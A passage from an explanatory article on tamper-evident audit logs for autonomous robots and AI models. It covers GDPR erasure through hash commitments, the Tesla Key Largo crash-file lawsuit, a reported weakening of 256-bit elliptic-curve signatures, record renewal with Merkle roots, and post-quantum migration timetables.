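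These laws mostly give authorities access to the records, so an injured person may need a court order to see them. Some retention periods are also short. A company that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted them long before the woman in Tempe sued. Regulators could at least make later rewriting detectable with little effort, by requiring companies to send them a daily Merkle root of the records.

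### Erasing personal data from a permanent log

Keeping more data for longer conflicts with privacy law because the records can include personal data, such as a delivery robot's video of everyone it passes. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can often have their personal data erased, and companies may not keep it longer than they need it. But any deletion from an append-only log shows up as tampering, and nobody can realistically remove an entry from a large public blockchain.

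The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, published draft guidelines on blockchains in April 2025. The Board does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse for ignoring people's rights. As a general rule, it advises against putting personal data on a blockchain if this conflicts with data protection principles. It warns that if the designers made no provision for erasure, complying with an erasure request may require deleting the entire chain.

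The usual remedy is to keep the recording in ordinary storage and log only a commitment to it, c = hash(r, m), where m is the recording and r is a random number. To erase the recording, the operator deletes both m and r. The value c stays in the log, so proofs about all other entries still work. The operator should make a separate commitment for each short recording, because if one commitment covered a whole day, deleting any part of that day's recording would make the rest uncheckable.

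The random number is essential for short entries. An ordinary Estonian number plate has three digits and three letters, which allows at most 17.6 million combinations. If the operator logged a hash of the plate without the random number, someone with a laptop could hash every combination within seconds and recover the plate, even after the operator had deleted the original.

While the operator still holds m and r, it can link the commitment c to a person, so it has to treat c as personal data too. Witnesses may not have to, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone.

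The size of a log entry can also reveal private information. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, notes that a large entry in a medical log may reveal that a patient had a scan. Kao's design, informed by work at Codebat Technologies, gives every event a record of the same size. Each record consists of k hashes, of items such as the inputs, outputs and software environment, and a signature covering all the hashes. Kao proves that an attacker's chance of making one record fit two different events is at most k times the chance of finding two pieces of data with the same hash.

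As described, the design hashes the event's details but doesn't require adding a random number. In a drug trial with two treatment groups, anyone who knew the other details in a field could try both groups and see which one matched the hash. Kao's proof against forgery assumes that the attacker doesn't have the signing key, but a dishonest operator does have it. His proof of what he calls non-equivocation shows that two different histories cannot end in the same hash. This does not prevent a split view, so the design would also need witnesses.

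Erasure also destroys evidence. Once the operator has deleted a recording, the investigator can see that it existed at 2:10 p.m. but not what it showed. The GDPR makes exceptions for data that a company needs for legal claims or must keep by law, so the operator can and should preserve everything relevant after a collision. The exceptions help less when nobody reports an injury until months later, after the operator has deleted the recording on its routine schedule.

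If someone whose face appears in the training recordings has them deleted, an auditor can no longer repeat the parts of version 8's training that used them. A zero-knowledge proof made before the deletion would remain valid. Without such a proof, the auditor could check the training before the deletion and sign the result, but later investigators would have to trust her.

### The crash file that Tesla said it did not have

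In April 2019 a Tesla Model S ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. Its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, was on, and the driver was reaching for his phone. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Her family and Angulo sued Tesla, which said it did not have the detailed recording of the crash.

The police still had the car's Autopilot computer. An expert for the plaintiffs copied its memory and found traces of the missing file, The Washington Post reported in August 2025. Within minutes of the crash, the car had packed its video and sensor data into a single file, sent it to Tesla, and then marked its own copy for deletion. Tesla later found the file on its servers and denied hiding it deliberately.

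The plaintiffs used the data to reconstruct what Autopilot had detected before the crash. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and the driver 67 per cent. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

The plaintiffs needed proof that the file existed, and they got it only because the police had kept the computer and nothing had overwritten the traces. Hashing or signing the file on Tesla's server would not have helped them, because they could not get the file. If the car had also sent the file's hash to an independent log, they could have shown that the file existed without recovering deleted data.

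A company that withholds such a file would take a greater legal risk under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. If a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If it doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the manufacturer can try to rebut this. The duty covers only evidence that the manufacturer has, so a claimant may first have to show that a recording exists, as the plaintiffs did in Florida.

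## What happens to the records when signature algorithms weaken

EU carmakers must keep a model's approval documents for ten years after production ends, and the signature algorithms that protect such records may not stay secure that long. In December 2026 the US government warned that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use.

### What the companies and governments have disclosed

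On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA), which sets the cryptographic rules for American national security systems, told the owners of those systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which aims to resist quantum computers. Its press release gave a new reason, which was that AI companies had reported discoveries that affect the security of some systems in use (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, urged everyone to migrate as soon as possible.

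On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing software bugs won't remove them. They do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. The companies have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

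No official source has named the weakened algorithms. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST's statement of 3 December (NIST, 2026) does not name them. NIST did say it would soon publish a faster timetable for retiring the old algorithms.

### What outsiders infer

Most suspicion about weakening concerns elliptic-curve signatures. The secret key is a large number, from which the signer's computer calculates the public key, a point on a curve. The best published method for recovering the number from the point takes about 2¹²⁸ steps on a 256-bit curve. The most common 256-bit curves are P-256, secp256k1 (used by Bitcoin), and the curve used for Ed25519 signatures. The older RSA algorithm relies instead on the difficulty of factoring large numbers.

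The NSA's advisory tells operators to look for algorithms outside its approved lists. Its examples include elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, the signature family that includes Ed25519, and pairing-based cryptography. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, notes that these examples all point to 256-bit curves and omit RSA. He concludes that these curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought.

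Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, found another clue in the advisory's exceptions. It allows RSA-2048 in some old equipment but not P-256, even though NIST rates P-256 as about as strong as RSA with 3,072-bit keys. Either P-256 is now weaker than RSA-2048, or the NSA knows of no equipment that can use P-256 but not P-384. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less convinced than Valsorda. Earlier NSA guidance already specified P-384 and RSA-3072, so the advisory could have recommended them without any new attack.

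The browser makers' response supports Valsorda's reading. On 15 March 2027, Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities that use P-256 keys, and it will show a full-page warning on sites that still depend on them, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026). About one in four unexpired web certificates comes from such an authority (Hurst, *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, 2026). Chrome will still accept authorities with RSA-2048 keys, which Garrett takes as a sign that P-256 is now the weaker of the two.

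Mozilla, which makes Firefox, is also moving away from P-256 but has set no date. It said it had no inside information, according to AsiaOne's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026). In the same report, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi saw no sign that the browser makers believed a practical attack existed.

Valsorda is probably right about which algorithms are affected, but the public evidence doesn't show what an attack would cost. A state accused of an illegal drone strike might consider paying $100 million to forge its records, but nobody would pay that much to forge a delivery robot's log.

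### The lattice papers are a separate matter

On 30 November, two days before the advisory, Anthropic published research on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. The security of ML-DSA, the main post-quantum signature standard, depends on lattice problems being hard to solve. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the NSA's advisory to this research, but Anthropic and OpenAI say the research is unrelated to the undisclosed weaknesses.

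The main result is a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. Its running time grows roughly as n^(log n), where n is the size of each component of the lattice, much more slowly than cryptographers expected. But ML-DSA keeps n fixed at 256 and gains strength by adding components, so the advantage for very large n does not help an attacker. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version of ML-DSA this way. Older attacks need far fewer operations but are also far beyond practical reach.

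The group expects researchers to improve the algorithm, and it recommends the highest security level that each application can support. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) advises organisations that already use ML-DSA to do nothing for now.

### One update, signed in 2025

Suppose the robot operator released version 5 of its navigation model in May 2025. The release manager signed the file's hash with a P-256 key, and a timestamping authority, which also used P-256, stamped the signature that evening. In June, a robot running version 5 broke a cyclist's arm. Suppose also that by the time the case reaches court in 2029, anyone with $50,000 can calculate a private key from a P-256 public key.

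The operator could always have signed a different file with its own key, but only the authority could issue a token dated May 2025. In 2029 the operator can calculate the authority's key. It takes a more careful model that its engineers trained in 2028, signs it as version 5, and issues a token with the original release date, and both signatures are valid.

Others can use the same method against the operator. An opponent could fabricate a memo in which the release manager admits that version 5 brakes late, and attach a signature that verifies as hers. The operator could also dismiss a genuine memo as a forgery, and the signature would no longer settle the question.

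Now suppose the authority had put that day's tokens into a Merkle tree and a newspaper had printed the root. The court asks for an inclusion proof. If the tree has about a million entries, the proof is 20 hashes that connect the genuine version 5 to the printed root, and the court can check them without relying on any signature. To fit the false version into the tree, the operator would have to find data that match an existing SHA-256 hash. With the best known method, even a quantum computer would need about 2¹²⁸ steps to do this.

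| Evidence from 2025 | Can someone forge a different version 5 in 2029? | Can the operator disown the genuine one? |
|---|---|---|
| Signature only | Yes | Yes |
| Signature and P-256 timestamp | Yes, by forging both | Yes |
| Signature and timestamp under a published root | Not without breaking SHA-256 | Not credibly, if nobody could forge P-256 signatures in 2025 |

The last row requires the tree to cover the release manager's signature as well as the file's hash. Otherwise the court would know that the file existed in May 2025, but not that she had approved it by then.

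A root that survives only in a file with witnesses' signatures is weaker evidence than a printed one. Witnesses commonly use Ed25519, so a forger might be able to sign a false old root in their names. But each witness stores the latest root it has signed. The court can get that root directly from the witnesses and demand a consistency proof connecting it to the old one. The proof uses only hashes, so a false old root will fail.

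### Which systems use the doubtful algorithms

| System | What it uses | What it can move to |
|---|---|---|
| Sigstore | P-256 by default for signers' short-lived keys, P-384 for its certificate authority, P-256 or Ed25519 for its logs | P-384 or RSA-3072 as a stopgap, then ML-DSA once its services and users' software support it |
| Security chips (TPMs) | RSA-2048 and P-256 on most chips more than a couple of years old | RSA-2048 on the same chip as a stopgap; ML-DSA usually requires a newer chip |
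| Protected server hardware | P-256 for reports from Intel's TDX; P-384 for AMD's SEV-SNP, NVIDIA's GPUs and Amazon's Nitro | P-384 as a stopgap; ML-DSA depends on the manufacturers |
| Bitcoin | secp256k1 for payments, SHA-256 for linking blocks | Post-quantum signatures, if users agree to change the rules |
| Ethereum | secp256k1 for accounts, pairing-based signatures for approving blocks | Hash-based signatures, which its researchers have proposed |
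| Pairing-based zero-knowledge proofs | Curves such as BN254 and BLS12-381 | Hash-based proofs such as zk-STARKs, which are usually larger |

A weakness in secp256k1 would let thieves spend other people's bitcoins but not rewrite old blocks, because SHA-256 proof of work protects those. A root that an operator anchored in Bitcoin in 2025 would remain good evidence. New roots in Catena would be less reliable, because a thief could spend the coin that links them and add a false root to the sequence. On Ethereum, signatures determine which history counts, so an investigator would want a block hash that somebody had saved before the signatures became forgeable.

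Many pairing-based proof systems have public parameters that conceal a secret number. Anyone who calculated this number could prove false statements, such as that version 5 had passed a safety test it had failed. An old proof is still convincing if its hash was in a published log before anyone could calculate the number.

### Renewing old records

An operator can protect old records by renewing them before their algorithm fails. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta described the idea in 1992, and an internet standard called Evidence Record Syntax has set out a format for it since 2007. For version 5, the operator would:

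1. Collect the file's hash, the signature, the timestamp token, the certificates for both keys, and evidence that nobody had revoked them.
2. Hash all of this into a Merkle tree together with its other old records.
3. Get a new timestamp on the root from an authority that uses ML-DSA, and publish the root.

A court in 2035 would first check the new timestamp. If it dates from January 2027, the old token existed by then. If nobody could forge P-256 signatures in January 2027, the old token is genuine, and so the release manager's signature dates from May 2025. The operator can repeat the process whenever the newest algorithm begins to look weak. One timestamp covers a million records, so most of the work is gathering the certificates and revocation data before they disappear.

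The court's reasoning depends on when forgery first became possible, and Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping the dates of their discoveries secret. They also warn that laboratories outside the United States are doing such research. If someone else could already forge P-256 signatures in the autumn of 2026, a renewal in January 2027 might preserve a forgery. Records under roots published years earlier do not have this problem. For other records, each month of delay makes it easier for an opponent to argue that the renewal came too late.

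If the hash function weakens, the operator has to hash the original data again with a stronger one. Stamping the old hashes again would not help once someone can find different files with the same hash, because two files could then fit the same renewed record. An operator that has deleted a recording and kept only its commitment can't rehash the recording, so it should have the commitment stamped under a stronger hash function while the old function is still secure.

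### Post-quantum signatures

ML-DSA signatures take between 2,420 and 4,627 bytes, depending on the security level, compared with 64 for the P-256 signatures they replace. If 1,000 robots each signed one log entry a second, the signatures would take up 5.5 gigabytes a day with P-256 and 400 gigabytes with the strongest version of ML-DSA. Signing only one Merkle root an hour for all the robots would reduce the 400 gigabytes to 111 kilobytes. Chrome plans to use a similar method for websites, called Merkle Tree Certificates, in which one signature can cover many certificates.

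Hash-based signatures rely on a hash function instead of lattices or elliptic curves. In the simplest kind, which Leslie Lamport invented in the 1970s, the signer draws two random numbers for each of the 256 bits of a message's hash and publishes the hashes of all 512 numbers as the public key. To sign, the signer reveals the first number of each pair if the corresponding bit is 0 and the second if it is 1. The receiver hashes the revealed numbers and compares the results with the public key. A forger would need numbers that the signer has not revealed, and could find them only by inverting the hash function.

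Each such key is safe for only one message. After two signatures, both numbers are public for about half the pairs, and a forger needs a message whose hash matches on the other 128 bits. After four signatures, only about 32 bits have to match, and a laptop could find a suitable message within minutes. Practical schemes therefore place many one-time keys under a single Merkle root. Two of them, LMS and XMSS, require the signer to record which keys it has used, so restoring a signing computer from an old backup can lead it to reuse a key. SLH-DSA, which NIST standardised in 2024, doesn't need this record, but its signatures take between 7,856 and 49,856 bytes.

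A signature of a few kilobytes hardly matters for a model file of several gigabytes, and an operator may release only a few dozen updates a year, so hash-based signatures suit releases well. They would still be secure if someone turned the lattice research into a practical attack on ML-DSA.

Signing data with both an old algorithm and a new one protects against a flaw in either, provided the receiver accepts the data only when both signatures are valid. A forger then has to break both algorithms. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), a memorandum to US government agencies, requires this check and calls the method an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap".

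An operator can easily weaken a two-signature scheme by letting robots accept either signature so that old machines keep working, because a forger then needs to break only the weaker algorithm. If 256-bit curves are weak, combining ML-DSA with Ed25519 also adds little protection, while combining it with SLH-DSA gives two independent defences.

### Robots that cannot be upgraded

A robot's first boot program is stored in read-only memory and may contain a P-256 public key for checking the software it starts. The operator can't replace that key remotely but can add an ML-DSA check to the program that downloads updates. This would stop forged updates sent over the network, but someone who opened the robot could still install forged software directly.

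The security chip is a similar problem. On most older chips, the only alternative to P-256 is RSA-2048, which takes much longer to sign. Garrett worries about this delay for computers that use the chip for every connection, but it matters little for a robot that sends the city one report each morning. RSA-2048 is only a stopgap because a large quantum computer would break both algorithms.

Garrett also suggests comparing the costs of attacks. He estimates that extracting a key from a chip costs tens of thousands of dollars at most. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, a P-256 key in a chip is probably still safer than a stronger key on an ordinary disk. This is less reassuring for an auditor, because someone who breaks the algorithm needs only the public key and leaves no physical damage for an inspector to find. Once this is possible, publishing the robot's reports in a log would not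 help, because a forger could produce a false report on the day it is due.

Such robots eventually need new chips or have to leave service. Vought tells agencies to prioritize replacing systems that cannot support post-quantum cryptography. Chrome's deadline covers only publicly trusted certificate authorities. Robot makers can run private ones for their updates, so the deadline will not force them to act.

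### Migration dates

The federal dates in the table come from Vought and *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto*. Those for national security systems come from Otto and Wiley Connect's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. NIST's date comes from Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026).

| Who | What has to change | Date |
|---|---|---|
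| US national security systems | New purchases must use quantum-resistant algorithms | 1 January 2027 |
| Chrome | Stops trusting certificate authorities with P-256 keys | 15 March 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Migrate their own systems | First half of 2027 |
| US civilian agencies, most important systems | Key exchange for encryption | 31 December 2030 |
| US civilian agencies, most important systems | Signatures | 31 December 2031 |
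| NIST | Advises against RSA and elliptic curves of every approved size | After 2030, with a faster timetable to come |
| US civilian agencies and national security systems | All remaining systems | 2035 |

The American schedule puts encryption a year before signatures. This order makes sense for secret messages, because a spy can record them now and decrypt them later, whereas someone who forges a signature in 2031 cannot use it to break into a connection that ended in 2026. But a signature forged on an audit record in 2031 can still change what a court believes about 2026. Operators can protect their existing records now, without waiting for new signature software, by hashing them into a Merkle tree and publishing the root.
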